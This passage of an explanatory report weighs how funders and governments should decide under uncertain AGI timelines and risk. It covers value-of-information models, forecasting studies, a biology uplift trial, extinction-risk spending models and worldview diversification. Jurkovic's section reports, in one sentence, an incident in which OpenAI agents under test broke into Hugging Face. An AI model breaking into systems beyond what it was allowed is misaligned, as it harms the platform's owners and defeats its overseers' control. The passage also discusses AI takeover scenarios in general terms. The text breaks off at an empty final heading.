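Cook's summary swaps the gains from two changes in belief. It gives a 40% gain for moving from near certainty in medium timelines to near certainty in short ones, and 20% for the reverse. The figures and Cook's discussion of the results both show that the larger gain goes to someone who was sure of short timelines and learns that they are medium. In this model it is worse to expect AGI too soon than too late, probably because a funder who spends early gives up years of returns and has little left if AGI takes longer.

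The gains of roughly 20% to 45% are for someone who goes from certainty in one view to certainty in the other, which few people do. Cook's figures can also be used to estimate the gain for a funder who thinks the two views are equally likely. If this funder had to choose between the two money plans, the medium plan would be slightly better, at 0.175 against 0.170. Learning which view is right before choosing would raise the expected result to 0.1925, a gain of 10%. A plan designed for even odds would do at least as well as the medium plan, so knowing for certain which view is right is worth at most 10% to this funder.

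Real forecasts are worth less than that. Cook found little or no gain when a funder's credence in short timelines changed by less than about ten percentage points, and very little even when it rose from 40% to 60%. This fits the divided budget above, because the funder in Cook's model can also adjust gradually. Raising credence in the short view from 50% to 75% brings the median forward only from 2030 to 2028.

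Cook guessed the model's parameters and expected a more robust version to show smaller gains. Cook also thought the AI safety community was spending far less than even the medium view justified. If so, more spending was justified under either view, and a better forecast would have helped funders only to decide how much more to spend.

Forecasts made in 2026 differ by more than the twelve years between Cook's two medians, so someone who is certain of one extreme probably has more to gain from being corrected now than in 2022. The gain is much smaller for someone in the middle who already plans for both extremes.

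### Questions that would change forecasters' minds

Funders can pay for answers to nearer-term questions that bear on when AGI will arrive or how dangerous it will be, but they can't buy perfect information about either. Some of these nearer-term questions are much more useful than others. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024), a report for the Forecasting Research Institute, tested a way to find the useful ones.

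The researchers interviewed 24 people, 21 of them experts on AI or existential risk and three of them superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would greatly change that estimate. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions with precise rules for settling them. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, which let the researchers pick a smaller set for more careful forecasts. They compared 13 of their own questions with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and a similar website, Manifold.

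For each question, a forecaster estimated the probability of the event c, and the probability of extinction U if the event happened. The researchers scored the question by how far its answer would move the forecaster's estimate of U, on average:

Score = P(c) · KL(P(U | c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) · KL(P(U | not c) ‖ P(U))

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The researchers then divided each question's score by the highest possible score, which a question would get only if its answer settled whether extinction would happen. An almost impossible event gets a low score even if it would be a huge shock, and so does a likely event that would surprise nobody.

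One forecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1%. They saw a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections or the internet. If that happened, their estimate of extinction would rise to 10%. This event therefore accounted for half of the risk they saw (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%), and for them the question of whether it would happen scored 25% of the maximum.

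Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the researchers' questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). The best question, about an AI accident that kills more than a million people and is followed by an ineffective response, scored 6.3%, compared with 0.3% for the best popular question.

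The ratio of nine is less reliable than it sounds, because only eight people gave the scores and single respondents pushed up the averages for the top two questions. The person in the example above accounts for most of the bank-account question's average of 3.6%. The popular questions were also easy to beat, since people choose them because they are interesting, not because the answers would help predict extinction. All the forecasts are conditional and many cover decades, and there is little evidence that people are good at conditional or long-range forecasting. Several forecasters at first gave answers that contradicted each other.

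A question's score also depends on who does the scoring. The eight superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, while a separate group of 11 concerned experts put it at 17%. The experts' most informative question was whether the world would still lack an AGI safely aligned with human aims in 2070. It scored 15% with them and 0.4% with the superforecasters. The experts also found questions for 2050 to 2070 far more informative than those for 2030, at an average of 5.9% against 0.6%, so the questions they found more informative would generally resolve too late to guide decisions this decade.

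McCaslin and colleagues call their score the "value of information", but it measures a change in belief, not a change in a decision. In the example of the funder with two programmes, the 60%-accurate forecast is worth nothing to the funder, yet at even odds it scores 2.9% on their scale, which would place it third among the 23 questions they compared. A question with a much lower score could be valuable to a funder who is close to the flip point. Strictly, the score is the value of information to a forecaster who is paid for accuracy and whose only decision is what probability to report. To find out whether a question matters to a foundation, someone would also have to ask the foundation what it would do after each answer.

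### A trial with the updates written down first

Most of the questions in that study won't be settled until 2030 or later, but forecasters got an answer within months from a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They gave 77 people access to the internet and the leading language models, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The novices worked for eight weeks without a teacher on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic code.

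Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three tasks at the core of the process, against five of the 76 without them (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the researchers could not rule out a real effect in either direction. The group with language models got further through most of the intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

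The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 77 forecasters for predictions before the results were in. Their median forecasts were success rates of 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the group with language models. The virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were the most accurate, with 8% and 16%. Most forecasters expected the models to help novices more than they did.

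The forecasters had also estimated the risk that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. After they saw the results, 65 of them answered again, and their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. This seems a sensible reaction to a surprising but imprecise result. The same institute, the Forecasting Research Institute, had found a larger change in the other direction in its 2025 safeguards study, where the experts' median estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if models reached certain abilities.

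The value of the change from 0.3% to 0.2% depends on what someone would do about it. Suppose a government would pay $10 million to prevent one death and is considering a programme that would halve the risk for that year. Counting only 100,000 deaths per outbreak, the programme is worth up to $1.5 billion if the risk is 0.3%, and up to $1 billion if it is 0.2%. The update changes the decision only if the programme costs between those two amounts. If it costs $1.2 billion, the update saves the government from spending $200 million more than the programme is worth.

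The trial cost $1.9 million, according to one of its organisers (METR, 2026). In this example, a 1% chance of saving $200 million would be enough to justify that cost. Research that costs a few million dollars can easily be worth the money when it bears on a billion-dollar decision, even if it probably won't change that decision. The organiser says the forecasters' revisions were helpful for decision-making but doesn't name a decision that changed.

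The forecasters also estimated how a future trial would change their views. If a repeat with 2026 models found that 25% of people with language models succeeded and only 5% of those without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. They did not expect that result, because their median forecast of the success rate with 2026 language models was 7%, and half of them put it between 6% and 7.5%. Based on these forecasts, a repeat would probably change their estimate of the risk very little.

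There are good reasons to think these forecasters were too sure of themselves the second time. They had just been wrong by a factor of five, and their new forecasts stayed close to a single imprecise result from models that are now old. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, for example about which DNA fragments to use, while 2026 models gave better advice. If bad advice was a large part of what held the novices back, the 2025 result is weaker evidence about the risk today, and a new trial would be worth more than the forecasters thought.

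### Short-run forecasts and plans that can change

Information about the near future is easier to get than information about 2050 and is nearly as useful for many purposes. Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, used a mathematical model to show why it is nearly as useful. In each period a planner chooses a level of activity, such as a tax rate, and loses more the further it is from the level that suits current conditions. Changing the level also causes a loss, which rises with the square of the change, so moving ten units at once loses ten times as much as moving one unit in each of ten periods. The planner gets new forecasts of conditions at all future dates in every period.

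In the model, when changes are expensive and the planner can count on better forecasts later, forecasts of the next period are worth more than forecasts of the distant future. An event now ten years away will later be one year away, and a good one-year forecast will then correct any errors in the ten-year forecast. If each forecast is considered separately, the long-range ones are often worth more, because early warning lets the planner move gradually.

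Millner and Heyen imagined letting the planner divide a fixed amount of accuracy among short- and long-range forecasts. The planner put most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead and almost none into those beyond ten periods. This held even when change was so expensive that the planner adjusted to less than a tenth of the variation in conditions.

A period in the model is the time between forecast updates, which could be a year. Most of the value would then come from forecasts one to four years ahead. That range already covers the event that matters most to someone who thinks automated AI researchers will arrive in 2027 or 2028. For someone who accepts the expert panel's median of 2050, the result suggests paying less attention to that date and more to what AI will be able to do in 2028.

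Decisions about AI often can't be adjusted later. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run the model, cannot take them back. The Northwest utilities couldn't adjust either once they had sold the bonds. In an article by the American Economic Association, Millner advised planners to "keep conscious of the fact that you can always adjust", but that advice doesn't fit commitments like these. For them, a long-range forecast at the start may be the only one that can help.

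The model also treats being too early and too late as equally bad, though a safeguard that comes a year after a disaster is much worse than one that comes a year before. It assumes that the planner is too small to affect the outcomes being forecast, which fits a city or a small foundation better than a leading AI company or the US government, whose choices help to determine when AGI arrives. The model probably understates the usefulness of short-run forecasts because it treats conditions in each year as independent, whereas an AI result in 2027 would also give forecasters some information about 2035.

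### What it costs to wait

The formulas leave out the time it usually takes to get information, during which the options may lose value. Suppose the funder with two programmes can wait a year for a forecast, but a fast programme that starts a year late is worth only 6 instead of 10 if AI comes soon. At even odds, waiting for perfect information gives an average of 7, compared with 6 from starting the fast programme today, so the delay cuts the gain from 3 to 1. The 80%-accurate forecast was worth 1.5 without the delay, but waiting a year for it gives an average of only 5.9, so the funder should start the fast programme now.

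Good evidence about AI is slow to produce. The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year, according to METR, and companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. AI companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, which is too short for a trial. The organiser therefore suggests running trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. This assumes that companies can tighten a model's safeguards after release and that the risk stays tolerable between trials.

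The organiser also argues that companies should build the safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since building them takes months. Each later trial is then worth more to a company that has done this, because it can act on the result in time.

Some information won't arrive in time, however much is spent on getting it. Sarma and colleagues write that waiting for the experts to agree is not viable, since they may keep disagreeing until AGI either arrives or plainly fails to. They still favour better forecasting, mainly because it helps people decide what to watch and when to reconsider a plan. But they acknowledge that under the shortest timelines most of the forecasting research they propose would not matter, because it would come too late.

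## Which choices depend on how soon or how dangerous AI will be?

Some decisions about AI would be the same whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2050, while others would reverse. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues call a policy robust if it would be worth having on any plausible date, and timeline-contingent if it makes sense only on some dates. For governments, the robust policies include hiring technical experts, learning to test AI systems, tracking AI progress and setting up forums for international coordination. Aggressive safety requirements in the next few years are timeline-contingent, because they make sense only if AGI is near. A wait-and-see approach to jobs and training is too, because it makes sense only if AGI is further off.

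Sarma and colleagues concede that even many of the robust policies may not be ready if AGI arrives by 2029, so they advise governments to start immediately with what they can do quickly.

They also match each kind of policy to the evidence that should guide it. Security policy should respond to what AI systems have been shown to be capable of. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not it is on sale, so governments need to test models before release. They advise basing security policy on the shorter of the plausible timelines. Labour policy can respond to effects that officials observe, such as job losses and falling wages. But governments have to prepare benefits and retraining in advance, because the legislation takes years. Retraining may also not be enough if automation is sudden.

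They think support for domestic AI research should continue no matter when AGI arrives, because stopping and starting is expensive. But that advice depends on how dangerous AI is, because a government that saw a 10% chance of disaster might not want to speed up AI research at all.

Private choices vary in the same way. Several of the examples below come from Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a research note on where efforts to make AI go well achieve the most.

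| Choice | When it looks best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Government capacity to test AI | Any date | Useful whenever AGI arrives |
| Detailed safety plans using existing techniques | AGI soon | There is no time to develop new ones |
| Shares in today's leading AI companies | AGI soon | Later, rivals may overtake them or valuations may crash |
| Outreach to students | AGI late | Students take years to become useful |
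| Support for candidates for state office | AGI late | They need time to reach higher office |
| Building up AI safety work in China | AGI late | It is slow, and China is more likely to lead later |

### The costs of preparing too early or too late

A common argument for planning around an early date is that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. If powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, governments will have paid for testing centres and trained staff earlier than necessary, but these would have been useful anyway. Sarma and colleagues call this the asymmetry of costs.

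They also give the case against it. Money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones. Premature rules can favour large companies over start-ups, hold back open-source developers and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions they prevent. These harms are spread out and slow to appear, so people tend to give them too little weight. The argument from asymmetry can also justify almost any spending, since advocates can defend each extra dollar by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

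The two sides mostly have different measures in mind. Testing centres are cheap and stay useful, so the asymmetry is a good argument for building them early. It is a much weaker argument for strict rules on companies, which cost a lot if AGI turns out to be decades away. The swine flu officials faced a similar distinction between ordering the vaccine and injecting people with it.

Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers for reassessing a plan, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. But they warn governments against committing now to an automatic response when AI passes some threshold. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, experts argue about what it means when AI crosses one, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, and policy did not change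 dramatically.

But that history is weak evidence against trip wires, because no government had promised to do anything when AI passed those tests. It may just as well show that officials who haven't committed to act tend not to act when a milestone is reached. The Montreal Protocol avoided both problems by fixing the date of each review without fixing the response in advance.

### Whether to plan for an early arrival

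People with limited time or money often have to choose which arrival date to plan for. As with the funder's two programmes, the value of a plan is an average weighted by probability:

Value of plan = Σₜ P(t) × impact of the plan in scenario t

Some people who work on AI safety argue for concentrating on scenarios where AI arrives early. They think their work would have more impact there because few others will have prepared and the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, is higher. Forethought accepts both points but thinks they leave out a lot.

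One omission is growth in money, researchers and knowledge. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work, has grown 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would be two to six times as large after eight more years. Researchers would also understand the problem better by then. But governments and other funders would have had longer to notice the danger, so any one person's contribution would matter less.

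Forethought also multiplies the reduction in takeover risk by how valuable the future would be without a takeover. It estimates that this future is 30–50% more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027, mainly because a very fast transition could leave a handful of people with most of the power. But it estimates that the 2035 future is 55–90% more valuable than the 2045 one, mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, would have more influence by 2045. These are rough judgements, and a reader who disagrees about China would rank the dates differently.

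Suppose a researcher and a funder can each reduce the risk of takeover by the following amounts if they plan for the right date. The numbers are invented, but the values of the future fall within Forethought's ranges.

| AI research automated by | Value of the future | Researcher's reduction in risk | Funder's reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.0 | 2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2035 | 1.4 | 1 point | 1 point |
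| 2045 | 0.8 | 0.5 points | 0.7 points |

The researcher does best in the 2027 scenario because there is work to do now, whereas the funder has little time to find good projects. If the three scenarios have probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, planning for 2035 is worth 0.5 × 1 × 1.4 = 0.70 to either of them. The other plans come out as follows:

| Probabilities (2027, 2035, 2045) | Who | Plan for 2027 | Plan for 2035 | Plan for 2045 |
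|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 50%, 20% | Researcher | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| 30%, 50%, 20% | Funder | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| 50%, 35%, 15% | Researcher | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| 50%, 35%, 15% | Funder | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

If the probability of the 2027 scenario rises from 30% to 50%, the researcher should switch to planning for 2027, but the funder should not, because the funder would need to think 2027 nearly three times as likely as 2035. Forethought similarly concludes that people who can work on AI takeover risk immediately should lean towards earlier dates, and funders towards somewhat later ones. For other goals, such as preventing a coup that uses AI, Forethought thinks effort achieves most if AGI is more than ten years away, because humanity is then more likely to avoid an AI takeover and benefit from the work.

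The table undervalues urgent work because it assumes that each plan is useless on any date except its own. If the researcher's plan for 2027 also achieved half as much by 2035 as a plan made for 2035, it would be worth 0.95 at the first set of probabilities, and the researcher should choose it after all. Work that produces results quickly can still help later, but a plan that takes until 2035 can't help in 2027. However, some slow work has to start now even if AGI is far away, because nobody can make up the lost years.

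The neglect argument also depends on what everyone else is doing. Tsvi argues in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* that people trying to reduce existential risk already overemphasize plans that help if AGI comes within ten years. If so, plans for later dates are the neglected ones.

### Jurkovic's advice for the next twelve months

Sarma and colleagues think it makes little practical difference whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030. Jurkovic thinks the timing determines what nearly everyone in AI safety should be doing, and now expects superintelligence by about early 2028 unless someone slows it down. If the leading company hasn't worked out how to make such a system safe by then, avoiding catastrophe may require a pause or a drastic slowdown within six to twelve months, and work that produces results after that would come too late.

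Jurkovic thinks that most non-technical people in the field are doing such work and should probably switch to one of three efforts. The first two are persuading AI companies to slow down without waiting for governments, and lobbying California to require a slowdown by law or executive order. The third is lobbying Congress or the White House, but only if an incident occurs that is about ten times as serious as the one in July 2026. In that incident, which METR reported in August, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jurkovic thinks outside technical experts should measure AI progress and look for evidence of danger, which a pause would need. Jurkovic would still keep some people working on making AI systems safe, in case there is no pause.

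The advice follows fairly directly from the forecast, so much of the disagreement is about the forecast. Jurkovic revised the date twice in nine months, in February 2026 because the earlier predictions for 2025 had been too bullish and again in November. Revisions this frequent make it hard to plan a job change around the date.

The November revision relied mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic, and METR notes that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations. Other METR results suggest that AI still lacks skills that research needs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. This is a reason to doubt that AI will run research alone within a year, but not a strong one, because Anthropic's research sped up despite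 this weakness.

Mowshowitz agrees that a plan is not good if it needs more time than 2027 allows, but says the same of a plan that fails if AI takes longer. An organisation that used up all its money and goodwill on a 2027 campaign would have no fallback in 2029. Similarly, in Cook's model of AI safety spending, expecting AGI too soon hurt a funder more than expecting it too late.

Quick campaigns also rely on slow work. *Best practices already exist*, an essay by the founder of an AI safety training programme, describes how one person at the campaign group ControlAI got members of the Canadian parliament on record and prompted hearings on superintelligence. It also counts 39 members of the US Congress who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. The essay gives a doubling time of 5.5 months, but if the handful was five, the number doubled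 about every 14 months. Still, the response to a serious incident depends partly on how many legislators already understand the problem, and Jurkovic's federal strategy needs such legislators.

A successful pause would make work that takes years to pay off more valuable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement would probably be necessary. A pause would then depend partly on diplomats and China experts, whose work looks too slow to matter under a 2028 forecast.

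Early dates don't always favour the quickest option either. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* discusses a federal AI bill that would stop states from passing stronger safety laws. Supporters say the country urgently needs to start building federal oversight, and that waiting for a better bill from a later Congress would delay it. Someone who accepts Jurkovic's forecast might agree about the urgency and still oppose the bill, because it could close off the California route before federal oversight was working.

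Agreeing now on when to reconsider a forecast can limit the damage if it is wrong. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) proposes that people worried about AI catastrophe should seriously rethink their focus if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did in 2025. Valentine admits to having no precise definition of this condition, which makes the commitment easy to escape. A list of abilities that AI is expected to have by then would be harder to argue with.

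### How much to spend on reducing the risk

For some choices the date matters less than the danger. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, modelled a society that divides its income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. People in the model care only about their own lives. If s is the share of GDP that goes to reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies:

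s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here η is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 times annual consumption per person. With a risk of 1% and a cautious η of 0.01, the formula gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8% of GDP.

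Jones then solved a fuller version. In the baseline, the risk is 1% and falls ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of it, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or 8.3% if the risk is only 0.5%. The same equation gives these results for other risks:

| Extinction risk over the decade | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
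|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23% |
| 5% | 33% |

Below a risk of about 0.24%, the best amount to spend is zero. The superforecasters in the *Conditional Trees* study put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% on average. Even if all of that risk fell in the next decade, their estimate would justify little spending on these assumptions. An estimate of 5%, the lower of the two median answers in a large survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, would justify a very large amount.

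The date makes much less difference. With the risk still at 1%, the same equation gives about 17% of GDP a year if the danger is five years away and 10% if it is twenty years away.

The best level of spending falls if life is valued less, just as it does if the risk is lower. At $5 million per life it is 8.3% of GDP, and below about $2.4 million it is zero. Counting future generations would raise all these spending figures. When Jones drew the uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges, the best level averaged more than 8% of GDP, and spending at least 1% was worthwhile in most cases.

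The model's weakest number is the effect of spending on risk, which nobody has measured. The model assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. If it would remove less than about 15%, the best choice in the baseline case is to spend nothing. The model is therefore better evidence that a 1% risk could justify spending large sums than that any particular programme is worth its cost.

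### When to accept the risk

In an earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked whether society should use a dangerous AI at all. The AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of use carries a probability δ of human extinction. Society should keep using it as long as:

v(c) ≤ g / δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the annual risk, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American, v is about 6. If the risk is 1% a year, g/δ is 10, so society should use the AI until people are rich enough that v reaches 10. If the risk is 2% a year, g/δ is 5, which is already below v, so society should never start. The break-even risk is about 1.7% a year.

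How long to continue at 1% depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number γ:

| γ | Years of use | Consumption rises by a factor of | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

At γ = 1, a 55-fold rise in living standards justifies a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2 or more, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life, so even infinite wealth isn't worth much risk. People who agree on a risk estimate can therefore still disagree about whether the risk is worth taking. The model also implies that poorer people would accept more danger than richer ones, because they gain more from growth.

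Jones acknowledges making up the two risk rates for illustration. Even at higher γ, large risks can become acceptable if AI cures diseases and lengthens lives, because it would then save lives as well as endanger them.

The model has society choose once, with no chance to learn more. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds the option of pausing first. The extension's original results came from faulty code. In the corrected version, pausing is the best choice for some parameter values.

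The economists Acemoglu and Lensman found, in Jones's summary, that it can be best to delay a technology with large benefits and harms when the harms are irreversible. Suppose, for example, that an AI system has an 80% chance of being safe and worth 100, with 10 of that coming in the first year, and a 20% chance of being dangerous and causing a permanent loss of 300. Releasing it now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 on average. Waiting a year for tests that show whether it is safe is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72 on average, because the company then releases it only if it passes.

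If the harm were only a loss of 10 that ended when the company withdrew the system, releasing it now would be worth 78 and waiting would be a mistake. Waiting would also be a mistake if nobody learned anything during the year, since releasing the system a year later without knowing more is worth only 12. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether researchers can learn about the danger from tests or only by putting the system into use.

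When tests do work, the decision doesn't need a precise risk estimate. In this example, waiting is better whenever the chance of danger is above about 3%, so someone who puts it at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% should both wait.

The opposing argument is that delay can be irreversible too. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably end in an AI winter. On this view, never developing superintelligence is worse than a moderate existential risk. If the example includes the possibility of a permanent pause, and the chance of danger is 20%, waiting is still better unless the pause is more than 72% likely to become permanent. If the chance of danger is 5%, a 7% chance of a permanent pause is enough to make immediate release better.

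Aschenbrenner and Trammell, whose work Jones also summarises, suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face great danger but not yet rich enough to spend what safety requires. Faster growth might then be safer, because it would shorten that period. Their conclusion and Acemoglu and Lensman's can each hold in their own models. Which one applies depends on whether the danger comes mainly from time spent at the current stage of technology, as with engineered pandemics, or from moving to the next stage.

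## How should money and effort be divided when forecasters sharply disagree?

A foundation that asked two respected groups in 2026 when powerful AI would arrive could get answers twenty years apart. There are four common ways to divide its budget when forecasts disagree like this. The foundation can average the forecasts and fund whatever looks best under that average, give each view its own share of the money, limit how much it could regret its choice, or spend part of the money now and decide about the rest later.

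### One budget under four rules

Suppose a foundation has $100 million for AI safety and trusts two camps of forecasters equally. The short camp gives powerful AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2030, and the long camp gives it a 10% chance. The foundation can pay for inspectors at AI companies, training for new researchers, or a centre that tests AI systems. The table shows what each would achieve with the whole $100 million. The inspectors and the training have the same payoffs as the fast and slow programmes in the earlier example.

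| Programme | AI comes soon | AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 10 | 2 |
| Training | 1 | 8 |
| Testing centre | 6 | 6 |

Assume for now that half the money achieves half as much.

Averaging the two forecasts gives a 45% chance that AI comes soon. At that probability, inspectors are worth 5.6, training 4.85 and the testing centre 6, so the foundation spends everything on testing. Neither camp would have chosen that, because the short-timeline camp values inspectors most, at 8.4, and the long-timeline camp values training most, at 7.3.

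If the foundation gives each camp half the money, it ends up with $50 million for inspectors and $50 million for training.

Regret is how much less a choice achieves than the best choice in hindsight would have. If everything goes to testing and AI comes soon, the regret is 10 − 6 = 4. The split with the smallest worst-case regret is $25 million for inspectors and $75 million for testing, which leaves a regret of 3 whether AI comes soon or late.

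The foundation could spend $40 million on the testing centre now and hold $60 million until a review in a year. If the review shows that AI is coming soon, the foundation pays for inspectors, who achieve 6 instead of 10 because they start late. Otherwise it pays for training, which is just as effective after the delay.

| Rule | Spending ($ million) | Result if soon | Result if late | Expected result at 45% | Largest regret |
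|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the forecasts | Testing 100 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| A budget for each camp | Inspectors 50, training 50 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | Inspectors 25, testing 75 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| Spend some, then review | Testing 40, reserve 60 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 4.0 |

The good result in the last row depends on the review always getting the right answer. Suppose instead that the review is right only 80% of the time, and that a testing centre opened a year late would achieve just 4 if AI came soon. The reserve is then worth about as much as spending the money on testing today, and less if the review is less reliable.

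The result of averaging depends heavily on how much the foundation trusts each camp. Testing is the best choice only while the combined probability is between about 29% and 50%. If the foundation gave the short camp slightly more than 57% of the weight instead of 50%, it would move all $100 million to inspectors. The choice of weights is partly a guess because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, AI researchers know the subject, superforecasters know forecasting, and nobody has evidence on which matters more for predicting AGI.

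The regret rule avoids this problem because it uses no probabilities, but that is also its main weakness. The foundation would put $25 million into inspectors even if both camps thought there was only a 1% chance of AI coming soon.

### Why a large funder might back several views

The best-known defence of separate budgets is *Worldview Diversification* (2016) by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. One worldview might favour proven charities for the world's poorest people, another helping farm animals, and another preventing global catastrophes. People may hold different worldviews because they disagree about facts, morality, or how to reason when the numbers are unreliable.

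One of Karnofsky's reasons is diminishing returns. Karnofsky guessed that in fields such as AI risk, once a funder was already giving tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and one unit of money achieves 5 under the best and 1 under each of the others. Giving ten units to the best worldview achieves only 10, while spreading them evenly achieves 5 + 9 = 14.

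Karnofsky distrusted calculations that rank worldviews because they depend on numbers with little evidence behind them. He treated several worldviews as roughly similar in expected value, since any of them could turn out to be the best after more careful thought. He accepted that the case for spreading money across worldviews weakens if one is orders of magnitude better than the rest.

Fairness is another reason to divide the money. If people with different values made an agreement before knowing which of them would be rich, they might decide that whoever got the money would put some of it into each person's favourite cause, up to the point of diminishing returns. By Karnofsky's numbers, the rich person would achieve half as much for their own cause, while the others would gain far more than the rich person lost.

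Spreading money across several fields also lets a foundation keep staff in each, so it can expand quickly in any of them if its views change. But Karnofsky did not recommend this approach to someone giving $100,000 a year, or to anyone who is confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

Diminishing returns also narrow the differences between the rules. Suppose each programme in the example needs four times the money to achieve twice as much. The three rules that spend everything now then lead to similar budgets:

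| Rule | Inspectors | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the forecasts | 35% | 26% | 40% |
| A budget for each camp | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 37% | 23% | 39% |

(Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.) Measured at the average forecast, giving each camp a budget achieved 13% less than averaging when returns were constant, but achieves only 0.2% less with these diminishing returns. The choice of rule therefore matters most when a funder is small compared with the field, or when a programme needs a large sum to work at all.

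### How worldviews became separate budgets

In January 2018 Open Philanthropy explained how it planned to put the idea into practice. It considered scoring every grant on one scale, but found that the choice of scale could decide which grants looked best. Suppose someone gives even odds to a chicken's life mattering 1% as much as a human's or not at all. Measured in human lives, a chicken is worth either 0.01 or 0, which averages to 0.005, enough to make work on farm animals look far better than helping people. Measured in chicken lives, a human is worth either 100 or an astronomical number, and the average makes helping people look far better. The two moral views don't determine which scale is right.

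Open Philanthropy planned to divide its money into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants and for deciding whether to spend now or save. It expected to put at least half the money into improving the long-term future and about 10% into straightforward charity. The size of each bucket would depend on how plausible its worldview seemed, how much was at stake if that worldview was right, and whether it had unusually good opportunities.

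*Worldview Diversification*, Coefficient Giving's current explanation of its approach, gives the lack of a common scale as the most compelling reason for it. The foundation accepts that it will therefore not maximise its impact by any single standard.

That reason doesn't carry over to AI timelines. The two camps are forecasting the same event, and we will eventually learn which was closer, so a funder can meaningfully average their probabilities, which it can't do with their values. Diminishing returns and distrust of the calculations still apply. The two kinds of disagreement often occur together, because someone who expects AGI in 2028 may also care more about distant generations than someone who expects it in 2050.

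### Gains from trade between budgets

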